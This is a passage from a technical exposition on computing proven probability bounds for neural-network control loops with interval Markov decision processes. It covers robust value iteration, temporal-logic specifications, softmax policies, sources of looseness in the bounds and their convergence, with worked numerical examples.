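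For models where the upper sequence can get stuck, Bahmani and colleagues first find the states whose value is exactly 0 or 1, then multiply the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. This forces the two sequences to meet. The reduced upper values can fall below the true value, however, so they are used only to decide when to stop. The algorithm returns the lower values, which get as close to the true value as the user wants if the factor is close enough to 1. An upper bound on the loop's success probability would need a separate calculation.

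Their second algorithm, strategy improvement, is exact apart from rounding. It fixes the adversary's distributions, solves the resulting ordinary decision process as a linear programme, and uses the sorting step to find better distributions for the adversary. It repeats these steps until the values stop falling, which took about five iterations on a model with 1,600 states.

Earlier versions instead fixed the controller's strategy and solved for the adversary's best response. Bahmani and colleagues point out that this leads to a linear programme with one variable for each corner of every ambiguity set. In a family of rows they construct, a row with 21 possible next states has 3.9 million corners.

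### Properties of infinite runs

Some specifications concern behaviour that never ends, such as returning to a charging station again and again. The paper by Bahmani and colleagues covers the whole class of such specifications known as ω-regular properties, which includes all of linear temporal logic over infinite runs. The method again forms a product with an automaton, but which automata are suitable depends on the intervals.

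Bahmani and colleagues call an IMDP stable if every transition has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of 0. The adversary can then change a transition's probability but cannot remove the transition. In an unstable model, some transition has a lower bound of 0 and a positive upper bound, so the adversary can remove it and change which states the chain can reach.

For stable models, "good-for-MDP" automata, which are designed for ordinary Markov decision processes, are sufficient. These automata may guess how the run will continue, for example that it will never again leave some region. Unstable models require either deterministic automata or "good-for-games" automata, which can resolve their guesses from the past alone, even against an opponent. Making an automaton deterministic can enlarge it exponentially, so stability can greatly reduce the computation needed.

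Stability also simplifies the calculation by reducing the problem to reaching a set of states from which success is certain. Bahmani and colleagues use a small unstable model to show that this reduction can fail. In that model, one action lets the controller win with probability at least 2/3. The adversary can still keep the chain out of the states where success is certain, but only by returning it to its starting state forever, in which case the adversary loses. A controller that maximised the probability of entering those states would choose a different action and win with probability only 1/3.

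Probability intervals computed from Gaussian noise are stable in exact arithmetic because the Gaussian density is positive everywhere. In floating point, rounding a tiny lower bound to 0 makes an interval unstable. Computing the bounds with the complementary error function avoids this out to about 38 standard deviations.

Such properties are uninformative for the running example, because its probability of staying in the safe set forever is zero. Properties about tasks that a run can complete in finite time are still informative, and LTLf can express them.

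Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms on models of a drone and a spacecraft with 787 to 7,200 states and up to 14.9 million transitions. Formulas that combined safety with eventually staying in the goal forever were consistently among the slowest to check.

### From the best action to a switching rule

In an IMDP, the lower bound takes the best action against the worst distribution:

lowₖ₊₁(qᵢ) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over γ in Γᵢ,ₐ of Σⱼ γ(qⱼ) lowₖ(qⱼ)

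where Γᵢ,ₐ is the ambiguity set of cell qᵢ under action a. The program runs the sorting step once for each action and records the action with the highest result.

The recorded actions form a lookup table. At run time, the controller finds the cell that contains x and applies the action recorded for that combination of cell, number of steps left and automaton state. Adams and colleagues use this method to convert the IMDP strategy into a rule for switching between feedback controllers.

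Suppose the example had a second controller that always applies u = 0.8. From cell 1, it sends the mean of the next state to between −0.2 and 0.2, and the worst exit probability falls from 0.0062 to 0.00003. In cell 2 it overshoots, with an exit probability of up to 0.023, and the worst exit probability is even higher in the cells further right. The best rule uses the constant controller in cell 1 and the neural controller everywhere else, which raises the two-step lower bound for cell 1 from 0.9919 to 0.99997.

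The choices of minimum and maximum determine what a bound means:

| Question | Actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the best rule guarantee? | Maximise | Minimise |
| What is the most that this rule could achieve? | Fixed by the rule | Maximise |
| What is the most that any rule could achieve? | Maximise | Maximise |
| What holds however the controllers switch? | Minimise | Minimise |

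Adams and colleagues report the bounds in the first two rows, which enclose the performance of the chosen rule. Gracia and Lahijanian report those in the first and third rows. Their interval contains the performance of both the chosen rule and the best possible one, so if it is narrow, the chosen rule is nearly optimal. Lahijanian and colleagues use the last row to verify a system whose switching the engineer does not control.

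### Why the bounds hold for every state in a cell

Let Vₖ(x) again be the loop's true probability of k further safe steps from x. The claim is that

lowₖ(qᵢ) ≤ Vₖ(x) ≤ upₖ(qᵢ) for every cell qᵢ and every x in qᵢ

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 all three numbers are 1. Now suppose the claim holds for k. Splitting the integral for Vₖ₊₁(x) over the cells gives

Vₖ₊₁(x) = Σⱼ ∫ Vₖ(y) T(dy | x), with the j-th integral over qⱼ

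≥ Σⱼ lowₖ(qⱼ) T(qⱼ | x)

≥ the minimum over γ in Γᵢ of Σⱼ γ(qⱼ) lowₖ(qⱼ) = lowₖ₊₁(qᵢ)

The first inequality replaces Vₖ(y) by its lower bound on each cell. The second holds because the abstraction is sound, so the probabilities T(qⱼ | x), together with the exit probability, form one of the distributions in Γᵢ. The minimum over Γᵢ therefore cannot exceed the average under that distribution. Reversing the inequalities proves the upper bound.

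The argument also holds for reach-avoid, where the values on goals and obstacles are fixed, and for temporal logic, with pairs (x, z) replacing x. It holds for a switching rule too, because the rule applies the same action throughout each cell. For reach-avoid and temporal logic, either the cells must align with the regions or the checker must use separate labels for the two bounds.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the noise or on how the engineer found the intervals. Adams and colleagues state the result for neural network dynamic models, and Mathiesen and colleagues prove their result by the same kind of induction.

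### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to the function f and the noise v used in the model. If the machine differs from them, its true probability can lie outside the bounds.

In the example, the one-step safety probability from x = −1 is 0.9938. It falls to 0.9772 if the true standard deviation of the noise is 0.25 instead of 0.2. A steady wind that shifts every step 0.1 to the left has the same effect. In both cases the probability is below the proven lower bound for cell 1, although the proof contains no error.

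The multi-step bounds also assume that the noise is independent from one step to the next, so gusts that last for several steps can break them even if each one-step probability is right. The model describes the state only at the time steps, not between them. A switching rule assumes that the controller knows which cell the state is in, so a sensor error near a boundary could make it apply the wrong action. If an engineer compresses the network after verification, the deployed controller is no longer the function that CROWN bounded.

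For a neural network dynamic model, the bounds do not account for the network's prediction error. An engineer who can prove a limit on that error can include it by enlarging the mean box. If the mean in the example could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, the mean box for cell 1 would grow from [−0.5, −0.1] to [−0.6, 0], and the one-step lower bound would fall to 0.9772. That bound would hold for every plant within the stated error.

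### Software

In 2025 Mathiesen and colleagues listed five tools that support value iteration on IMDPs:

- PRISM and Storm are general probabilistic model checkers.
- bmdp-tool is a more specialised program for bounded-parameter decision processes, an older name for IMDPs.
- IntervalMDP.jl, which Mathiesen and colleagues wrote in the Julia language, runs value iteration in parallel, including on graphics processors. It also accepts models that store each axis separately, which need a modified version of the sorting step.
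- IMPaCT builds the abstraction as well as checking it, and it can also use graphics processors.

In one comparison, IMPaCT could not handle the neural network benchmark, a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a neural control loop, an engineer would normally compute the intervals with a bound-propagation program and pass the resulting model to a model checker. For ω-regular properties, Bahmani and colleagues wrote their own Python implementation and used SPOT to translate formulas into automata.

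## Controllers that choose among discrete actions

In the loops considered so far, f is continuous, so a small cell has a small mean box. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) make f discontinuous. Their network outputs a score for each of a few actions, such as "push left" and "push right", and the controller takes the action with the highest score. Where the highest-scoring action changes, the control jumps from one value to another, and so does the mean of the next state.

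### Cells on a decision boundary

Suppose the plant in the example accepts only two controls, u = 0.5 (right) and u = −0.5 (left), and a network gives them the scores

y₁ = x for right and y₂ = 5x for left

The controller pushes right when x is negative and left when x is positive, so its decision boundary lies at 0, in the middle of cell 3. The mean of the next state lies between 0.3 and 0.5 from the left half of the cell, and between −0.5 and −0.3 from the right half. The smallest mean box that contains both ranges is [−0.5, 0.5]. This box includes 0, which no point in the cell produces, so the upper bound on the probability of staying in cell 3 is 0.683, while the true maximum is 0.302. If cell 3 were an obstacle that the controller passes on one side or the other, the model would allow it to drive straight into the obstacle.

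If the boundary crosses a cell, the mean box is at least 1 wide however small the cell is, because some of the cell's points have means near 0.5 and others near −0.5. In one dimension, a cut at 0 solves the problem. With more state variables, the boundary is usually a sloping or curved surface, which the faces of a grid of boxes cannot line up with.

A better approach is to bound each action separately. With the action fixed, the mean is again a continuous function of x, and the network only determines which actions are possible in the cell. Cell 3 then has two rows of intervals, one from the mean box [0.3, 0.7] for right and one from [−0.7, −0.3] for left. Although the rows resemble the actions of an IMDP, the adversary picks the row, because the network already fixes the action at each point and the model does not record where in the cell the state is. The upper bound on the probability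 of staying in cell 3 falls to 0.302, the exact value.

Some error remains because the model also allows a push to the right from x = 0.2, where the network would push left. This raises the largest exit probability from 0.0062 to 0.067. This error does shrink as the cell gets smaller.

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) use a network verifier to find the set of actions that the network might choose somewhere in each cell, and value iteration uses the worst of them. They applied the method to networks loosely based on an aircraft collision avoidance system, with nine possible advisories and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Their program splits any cell with more than one possible action until it reaches a minimum size. To save time, it first evaluates the network at the cell's corners, and if two corners give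 different actions, it splits the cell without calling the verifier. With four continuous inputs, this process took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

### Faulty actuators

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) study policies that always take the highest-scoring action, on a plant without noise. The randomness comes from faults in executing the action. In their experiments, each action was "sticky", meaning the actuator executed it twice in one step with probability 0.2.

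A fixed grid works poorly without noise like the example's Gaussian noise, which makes transition probabilities vary smoothly with the starting point. If the example had sticky actions instead, a push to the right from x would lead to x + 0.5 with probability 0.8 and to x + 1 with probability 0.2. From some points of cell 3, x + 0.5 lies in cell 4, and from others it lies in cell 5, so the probability of reaching cell 4 could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

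Bacci and Parker avoid the grid by making each set of next states a new state of the model. Their program starts from boxes of initial states and works forward. In the example, a push to the right takes the box [−0.2, 0] to [0.3, 0.5] with probability 0.8 and to [0.8, 1] with probability 0.2. These probabilities are exact, so an ordinary Markov decision process is enough. However, the model grows with the horizon, because each new box has several successors and may need splitting again.

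To find where the network takes a given action, the program appends an "action layer", whose output is negative if the network picks that action and positive if it picks another. It then applies branch and bound, using linear bounds on each ReLU much like those of CROWN:

- If the upper bound on the output is below 0, the network always takes the action in this box.
- If the lower bound is above 0, it never does.
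- Otherwise the program halves the longest side of the box and tries again, down to a chosen precision.

For the action "right" in the example, the output could be y₂ − y₁ = 4x. On cell 3 this ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, so the bounds don't determine whether the controller chooses "right". Splitting the cell at x = 0 determines the choice on each half, except at x = 0, where the two actions tie.

When the boundary between actions slopes, halving boxes never separates the actions completely, so a thin layer of undecided boxes remains at the precision limit. The 2020 paper defines each choice in the model as a region with a single action and does not specify how the program treats these boxes. A sound model must let the adversary choose any action still possible in them, as the model of Katz and colleagues does, because dropping the boxes would remove behaviour that the loop has.

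The 2020 experiments covered a pendulum with two state variables and a pole on a moving cart with four. Both networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the horizon was seven steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states and grew to 225,000 after 50 refinement steps. Each step split initial boxes with poor bounds and rebuilt their part of the model. The pendulum model took about 50 minutes. The cart model had about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes. The upper bound on the failure probability was 0 for part of the pendulum's starting region and close to 0 over large parts of the cart's.

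### Policies that draw their actions at random

Other policies use the scores as the basis for a random draw. The softmax function turns the scores y₁ to yₖ into probabilities:

probability of action j = exp(yⱼ) / [exp(y₁) + … + exp(yₖ)]

Random choice can help a policy explore during training or cope with an opponent who would exploit a predictable policy. It also makes the loop random even if the plant and actuators work perfectly. Bacci and Parker extended their method to this case in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The action probabilities vary from point to point, so the finite model is an IMDP with a probability interval for each action.

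The 2022 method also replaces boxes with template polyhedra. A template is a fixed list of directions, and the template polyhedron of a set is the smallest polyhedron that contains the set and has faces perpendicular to those directions. If the template has only the axis directions, the polyhedron is a box. In two dimensions, adding the diagonals gives an octagon, which can follow a sloping decision boundary more closely.

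To bound the scores over a polyhedron, the program solves mixed-integer linear programmes, optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron with input s and output h gets an extra variable d, which is 0 or 1, and the constraints

0 ≤ h − s ≤ Md and 0 ≤ h ≤ M(1 − d)

where M is a constant larger than any value in the network. If d = 0, the constraints force h = s, and if d = 1, they force h = 0. They therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and the solver finds the true minimum and maximum of each score. With k actions there are 2k such problems per polyhedron.

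Softmax is not linear, so the program applies it afterwards. The probability of an action is highest when its own score is at its maximum and the others are at their minimum. For the other scores, the paper's formula uses 1 minus the minimum instead of the minimum. On cell 3 of the example, this would give an upper bound of 0.142 on the probability of pushing right, although that probability is 0.5 at x = 0. The failure bounds reported below are guaranteed only if the program used the correct formula.

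The paper's proof also mistakenly lets the adversary take the upper end of every interval at once, even though these upper ends usually add up to more than 1. The theorem still holds, because the true action probabilities lie within the intervals and the induction used for the Gaussian model also works here.

### One cell with two actions

With two actions, the softmax probability of pushing right is

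p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(y₂ − y₁))

On cell 3, y₁ = x lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and y₂ = 5x lies in [−1, 1]. Combining the extremes gives a largest value of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for y₁ − y₂, and p₁ lies in [0.231, 0.769].

Those extremes never occur together, because both scores rise with x. The difference y₁ − y₂ is −4x, which lies in [−0.8, 0.8], so p₁ lies in [0.310, 0.690]. Interval addition lost precision in the same way when it treated the state and the control as independent. Bounding the difference avoids this loss, which even an exact solver incurs if it bounds each score separately.

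In Bacci and Parker's noise-free model, the system would thus move from cell 3 to [0.3, 0.7] with probability between 0.310 and 0.690, and otherwise to [−0.7, −0.3].

The program splits a polyhedron until no action's interval is wider than a threshold φ. With φ = 0.5, the separate bounds on cell 3 would force a split because their width is 0.538, but the bounds from the difference would not, since their width is 0.380. Before calling the solver, the program evaluates the policy at 1,000 random points and splits immediately if the sampled probabilities differ by more than φ. Only the solver can accept a polyhedron, so the sampling does not affect soundness. The program also uses these samples to choose the cut. For each direction in the template, it looks for the position that best separates high from low probabilities, measured by cross-entropy, and then cuts along the best direction.

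Softmax has no jump, unlike the hard choice between two scores, so the interval for p₁ shrinks with the cell and refinement eventually succeeds everywhere. Refinement takes longer when the scores are far apart, because the policy then switches from one action to the other within a narrow band.

### The 2022 benchmarks

The networks had two hidden layers, each with 32 neurons for the bouncing ball and 64 for the pendulum and for a car following another. The program ran on a four-core computer with a three-hour limit. "Merging" in the table means that the program replaced a new polyhedron with an earlier one that contained it, which reduces the number of states but loosens the bound.

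| Benchmark | Steps | Shape | φ | Merging | States | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting region | 20 | Box | 0.1 | Yes | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | Box | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | Box | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | Octagon | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
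| Car | 7 | Box | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | Octagon | 0.5 | Yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car | 7 | Octagon | 0.33 | Yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | 7 | Octagon | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Box | 0.5 | Yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

For the ball, octagons proved a failure probability of 0, so the bounds of 0.63 and 0.006 obtained with boxes are entirely abstraction error. On the car, templates with directions chosen to match the decision boundary did worse than octagons when the program merged polyhedra, giving a bound of 0.47 at φ = 0.33. Bacci and Parker suggest that such templates produce large polyhedra that eventually overlap the unsafe region.

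The bound of 0 is a weaker result for the network than it appears. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a failure probability of exactly 0 means that no sequence of actions leads to failure within 20 steps, and any other policy would also have a failure probability of 0.

The car's horizon is also very short. In the worst initial state, the car is 3 metres behind the lead car, closing at 4 metres per second, and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. Even if it brakes constantly, it collides after about 0.84 seconds. The seven steps must cover less time than that for the failure probability to be as low as 0.031.

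The experiments give no lower bounds on failure, so they do not show how much of the upper bound is real risk for the car and the pendulum. A lower bound would require the adversary to minimise over both regions and probabilities. It would also require a second labelling, because the current one marks a polyhedron as failed if any of its points has failed.

### Adding Gaussian noise

When a softmax policy controls a plant with Gaussian noise, the action and the noise are both random, and the grid of cells can handle both. From a given state x, the next state follows a Gaussian mixture with one component per action, weighted by the action probabilities. The construction of Mathiesen and colleagues for mixtures with state-dependent weights therefore applies, with the softmax intervals bounding the weights.

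With the example's usual noise, a push to the right takes cell 3 to cell 4 with a probability in [0.302, 0.683], and a push to the left does so with a probability of at most 0.006. The upper end for the mixture gives "right" its largest weight:

0.690 × 0.683 + 0.310 × 0.006 = 0.473

| Treatment of the action | Probability of moving from cell 3 to cell 4 |
|---|---|
| Adversary picks the action freely | 0.000 to 0.683 |
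| Softmax bounds from separate scores | 0.070 to 0.526 |
| Softmax bounds from the difference | 0.094 to 0.473 |
| True range | 0.098 to 0.434 |

The remaining error arises because the model bounds the weights and the means separately, although both depend on the same x.

### Replacing the mixed-integer step

Building the model took most of the running time in the 2022 experiments, and pendulum runs with smaller values of φ timed out, partly because of the mixed-integer problems. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-hard and, in the worst case, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear neurons. Bound propagation avoids the search that exact verification requires.

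The two approaches are closely related. Suppose the neuron's input lies in [L, U] with L < 0 < U, and the constraints use −L and U in place of the two M's. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it leaves

h ≤ U(s − L)/(U − L)

which is the upper line that CROWN uses. Bound propagation thus gives up the requirement that each neuron be either fully on or fully off. CROWN also keeps only one of the possible lower lines.

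Errors in the bounds on score differences have a limited effect on the action probabilities, because the curve that turns a score difference into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4. If the bounds are off by 0.1, each end of the probability interval moves by at most 0.025, which is small next to a φ of 0.33. On large polyhedra, where many neurons could be either on or off, the errors can be much larger, and the program would have to split more often. It could still be faster overall if each bound is quick enough to compute, but nobody seems to have measured this on the 2022 benchmarks.

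An engineer who makes the replacement should propagate bounds on the differences yᵢ − yⱼ, which requires only one more linear layer. For a polyhedron that is not a box, bounding the final linear function requires solving a small linear programme instead of checking the corners. With more than two actions, the extremes of the differences may not occur together, so some looseness remains. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on softmax that are tighter than the linear bounds in earlier work on transformers. These could reduce the looseness further, but each bound would require a convex optimisation.

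Research since 2022 has concentrated on the narrower problem of checking a single decision, such as whether a policy can choose an unsafe action anywhere in a given region. Marzari and colleagues describe the tools for this as the most mature. Only three of the methods in their comparison table cover more than one step. One relies on certificates from control theory, one monitors the system while it runs, and one applies temporal logic to an abstracted policy. None of them computes intervals of action probability for a finite model.

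## Where the bounds become loose

The proven lower and upper bounds on the probability of success can be far apart for four reasons. The linear relaxation may include values that the network never takes. The mean box may include combinations of coordinates that f never produces. Each cell has only one row of intervals, although its points have different transition probabilities. Finally, the adversary may choose a combination of interval endpoints that no single point of the cell produces.

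### The relaxation and the mean box

A loose relaxation enlarges the mean box, which widens the probability intervals. In the example, the interval for a jump from cell 2 to cell 3 is [0.625, 0.683] with the best CROWN slope, α = 1, and [0.302, 0.683] with α = 0, which is more than six times as wide. Better slopes or temporary splits fix this without adding states to the model.

The mean box causes a loss of its own when the coordinates of f move together. Take two state variables, noise with standard deviation 0.2 on each, and

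f(x) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

On the cell [0, 0.4] × [0, 0.4], the mean moves along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.4), but the mean box is the whole square. The target cell [0.4, 0.8] × [−0.4, 0] touches the square's lower right corner. A mean at that corner, (0.4, 0), would give a transition probability of 0.228, so this is the upper end from the mean box. On the diagonal, the probability is at most 0.025, reached at (0.2, 0.2). The convex hull gives exactly 0.025, but Adams and colleagues take all their upper ends from the mean box, so their models use the looser bound.

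### One row of intervals for a whole cell

In cell 1 of the example, the relaxation is exact, and the mean box adds no corners because there is only one state variable. The ten-step safety bounds are still 0.009 apart, at 0.9909 and just above 0.99999. The true probability is about 0.9937 from x = −1 and about 0.99999 from x = −0.6, so about 0.006 of the gap is a real difference between points in the cell. No better ambiguity set could remove that part, because the bounds have to hold at every point.

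The other 0.003 arises because the adversary may treat every return to cell 1 as a return to −1. The loop that starts at −1 leaves the safe set on its second step with probability 0.00008, but in the model this probability is 0.0019. Only smaller cells can reduce this loss.

### Endpoints that no single state combines

Suppose the task is to land in cell 1 or cell 3 after one step, starting from cell 1. To find the lower bound, the adversary gives as much probability as possible to the other states:

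| Next state | Upper end | Mean that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.6827 | −0.4 |
| Cell 4 | 0.0666 | −0.1 |
| Cell 5 | 0.0002 | −0.1 |
| Outside | 0.0062 | −0.5 |

These add up to 0.7557, which leaves 0.244 for cells 1 and 3. But these values require three different means, and the loop has only one mean at a time. Over all the means that cell 1 produces, the lowest probability of landing in cell 1 or cell 3 is 0.315, at a mean of −0.4. The upper bound of 0.697 exceeds the true maximum of 0.631 for the same reason. Every interval in the row is exact, so the looseness comes entirely from combining them.

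The two-step safety bound for cell 1 is not loosened in this way, because a single mean, −0.5, produces every endpoint that the sorting step uses. This mean gives the outside state and cell 1 their highest probabilities and cells 3 to 5 their lowest, and cell 2 gets the remaining probability.

With one state variable this happens whenever

- the values rise steadily from one end of the safe set to the other,
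- the mean nearest the bad end also makes leaving the safe set most likely, and
- the mean box is at most twice as wide as a cell.

The last condition matters because only cells with centres between the bad end of the mean box and its middle can break the pattern, and a box of that size has room for only one such cell. The pattern fails when good and bad states alternate along the axis, as when an obstacle lies between two passages. With several state variables, the adversary can also mix endpoints across the axes. Product-form ambiguity sets partly prevent this.

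### How the intervals shrink with the cells

For smooth additive noise, smaller cells do remove the gap. Start with one state variable and a noise density ρ that has a single peak at 0. Let the mean box have width b. Moving the mean by a small distance ds changes the probability of landing in cell qⱼ by at most ds times the integral of |ρ′| over the cell, measured from the mean. Adding these changes over the whole box gives

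Pᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ ≤ ∫ ∫ |ρ′(y − s)| dy ds, with y in qⱼ and s in the mean box

Now sum over all the cells and the outside state. The integral over y then covers the whole line. It equals 2ρ(0), because the density climbs from 0 to its peak and falls back to 0. Writing W for the total width of the intervals in the row,

W ≤ 2ρ(0) b

For Gaussian noise, 2ρ(0) is about 0.8/σ. If f has slope at most L and the cell has width h, a tight mean box has width at most Lh, so W ≤ 0.8Lh/σ. This bound does not depend on the number of target cells. A finer grid has more intervals in each row, but their total width falls in proportion to the cell size. With several state variables, the total width for a grid is, to first order, the sum of the totals for the separate axes.

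The probability gap follows from W. Two distributions that respect the same intervals satisfy Σⱼ |γ(qⱼ) − γ′(qⱼ)| ≤ W, with the outside state included in the sum, so the averages they give to any quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most W/2. Each step of robust value iteration therefore adds at most W/2 to the largest gap, where W is now the largest total of any row. If the cells line up with the regions of the specification, the two bounds start out equal, and after N steps

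gap ≤ NW/2 ≤ 0.4NLh/σ

The leftmost cell of the example follows this pattern as the grid becomes finer:

| Cell width | Total interval width | Limit from the formula | Two-step lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.307 | 1.596 | 0.99191 |
| 0.2 | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.99336 |
| 0.1 | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.99360 |

The true two-step probability from −1 is 0.99371.

The formula gives a rate of convergence but is a poor guide to how many cells a task needs. In the example, it requires about 4,000 cells to guarantee a ten-step gap of at most 0.01, but the actual gap is already smaller than 0.01 with five cells. This is because most of the probability mass the adversary can shift moves between cells with almost equal values.

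The gap between the bounds vanishes as h shrinks even if the mean box is not tight. Interval addition gives boxes two cells wide where the true mean is a single point, but those boxes also shrink in proportion to h, so the bounds still converge, with a larger constant. This argument requires the noise to have a density, because if one state variable has no noise, a small change in the mean can move all the probability from one cell to the next.

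### A finer grid can make the bounds worse

Adams and colleagues stated in 2022, without a proof, that the gap "monotonically decreases" as the cells shrink, and concluded that the strategy becomes optimal on an infinitely fine grid. For their Gaussian models, the derivation above supports the conclusion. The same argument works with a maximum over actions in every step, so the computed strategy approaches the optimal one. However, the decrease is not monotone, as the running example shows.

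Let the goal be [−0.2, 0.2], which is cell 3 of the original grid, and allow one step from cell 2. The original model gives the exact bounds, 0.625 and 0.683. Now halve every cell. The left half of cell 2 still contains the kink at −0.5, so its mean box is still [−0.1, 0]. The goal now consists of two cells:

- [−0.2, 0], with interval [0.341, 0.383] and its highest probability at the mean −0.1
- [0, 0.2], with interval [0.242, 0.341] and its highest probability at the mean 0

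The adversary can take both upper ends, for a total of 0.724, or both lower ends, for a total of 0.583, so the gap for the left half of cell 2 is 0.141, up from 0.058 for the whole cell before the split. Halving every cell again raises the gap for the leftmost piece to 0.147. A third halving lowers it to 0.077, because the kink is now outside that piece and its mean box finally shrinks.

Splitting the goal discarded the coarse model's range of probabilities for the goal as a whole. Gracia and Lahijanian also note that finer partitions can degrade the bounds. For a fixed controller, a program can keep the tighter bound for each state, since both models give proven bounds, and the gap then never grows from one round to the next.

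### Vanishing ambiguity

The scaling argument relies on integrating the density of additive noise. The 2026 paper by Gracia and Lahijanian gives a convergence condition for loops of the form x′ = f(x, u, w), where the noise w can enter in any way. The condition requires that w stays in a bounded set, that f is Lipschitz in both x and w, and that the density of the next state is bounded above.

The condition uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The paper measures it using one representative point in each cell. The ambiguity diameter of a model is the largest Wasserstein distance between two distributions in the same ambiguity set, over all safe cells and actions. An abstraction method has vanishing ambiguity if this diameter goes to 0 as the cells shrink.

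The Wasserstein diameter can be small even when the total width W is large. W measures only how much probability the adversary can move, while the diameter also depends on how far. If the adversary can move all the probability, but only to neighbouring cells, the diameter is still small on a fine grid.

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that vanishing ambiguity is enough for what they call asymptotic optimality. This means that, for every LTLf formula and every finite horizon, both bounds converge to the best achievable probability at the same rate over the whole safe set, and the computed controller's performance also converges to that probability. A program that refines until the gap between the bounds is below a chosen ε therefore always stops.

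The proof compares one step of the exact recursion with one step on the finite model and splits the difference into three errors:

1. The model replaces the value function by its minimum on each cell. The exact value function is continuous, because the noise smooths it, so this error shrinks with the cells.
2. The adversary replaces the loop's true distribution over cells by another one from the ambiguity set. The two are at most one ambiguity diameter apart.
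3. The model replaces the true next state by the representative point of its cell, which is at most one cell diameter away.

The edges of goals and obstacles complicate the proof. A state just inside the goal has succeeded and one just outside has not, so moving probability a tiny distance can change the probability of success. The proof therefore treats a thin strip of half-width ε around every such edge separately. The true distribution puts little probability in the strip because its density is limited. The adversary can bring in more from further than ε away, but each unit of probability moved that far adds at least ε to the transport distance. If the ambiguity diameter is φ, the adversary can move at most φ/ε this way. Making the strip thin first and the cells small afterwards drives both the probability already in the strip and φ/ε to 0. A step of robust value iteration never enlarges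 an error in the values it receives, so the total error over N steps is at most the sum of the errors introduced at each step.

It is still an open question whether the condition is also necessary. According to the paper, an abstraction that doesn't meet it might still give good results for a particular formula.

Controllers that take the highest-scoring action violate the assumptions because their f is discontinuous. In the earlier example with two controls, points on either side of the decision boundary have next-state means near 0.5 and −0.5. Any sound ambiguity set for a cell on the boundary must contain both distributions, so its diameter cannot shrink to zero under any choice of model. Bounds for the other cells can still converge under Gaussian noise, because the next state rarely lands in the shrinking band of boundary cells.

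### Set-valued abstractions

One type of model that meets the condition is the set-valued Markov decision process, which Gracia and Lahijanian adapted to continuous systems in 2025. It starts like the interval method for noise that is not additive, with pieces of noise of known probability and, for each cell and action, the reachable set of next states that each piece can produce. If the noise is unbounded, the last piece contains the whole tail. For each reachable set, the program then takes three steps:

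1. List the cells that the reachable set touches. They form a cluster.
2. Give the cluster the exact probability of the piece of noise.
3. Let the adversary decide how to distribute that probability among the cells of the cluster.

The model is sound because it splits each transition in the same way as the law of total probability. The true chance of reaching a cell is the sum, over all pieces, of the probability that the noise falls in the piece times the chance of reaching the cell given that it does. The adversary may choose these conditional chances freely, so the true ones are among its options.

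An example from the paper shows which distributions this excludes. From cell 1 of a row of six cells, five equally likely pieces of noise lead to cells 1 or 2, 2 or 3, 3 or 4, 4 or 5, and 5 or 6, respectively. No reachable set fits inside one cell, so every lower bound in the interval model is 0. The model therefore allows probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for the first three cells and 0 for the rest. The loop cannot produce this distribution, because the fifth piece always leads to cell 5 or 6.

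One way to tighten the bounds is to add intervals for groups of cells. Grouping the cells as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 excludes that distribution but still allows 2/5 on cell 2, 2/5 on cell 3 and 1/5 on cell 6, which is impossible because the fourth piece always leads to cell 4 or 5. Gracia and Lahijanian therefore also define multi-interval models, whose groups may overlap. Adding the group 4–5 excludes the second distribution.

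Even with overlapping groups, the paper's multi-interval model allows some impossible distributions. If the grid cuts cell 3 in two, only the second and third pieces of noise can reach either half, so the halves have a combined probability of at most 2/5. The model allows 3/5 because it limits each half separately and counts the same pieces for both. A set-valued model counts the probability of each piece exactly once. For the same cells, pieces of noise and reachable sets, its ambiguity set always lies inside that of the multi-interval model, whatever groups the engineer chooses, and its final bounds are at least as tight.

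Robust value iteration also becomes simpler. Each cluster has a fixed probability, so the adversary does the most harm by sending all of it to the cluster's worst cell:

lowₖ₊₁(qᵢ) = Σ over pieces c of P(c) × the lowest lowₖ(qⱼ) in the cluster of c

With several actions, the program takes the maximum over them as before. The step needs neither sorting nor linear programming, whereas a multi-interval model needs a linear program for every cell and action at every step.

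### Why reachable-set intervals fail to converge

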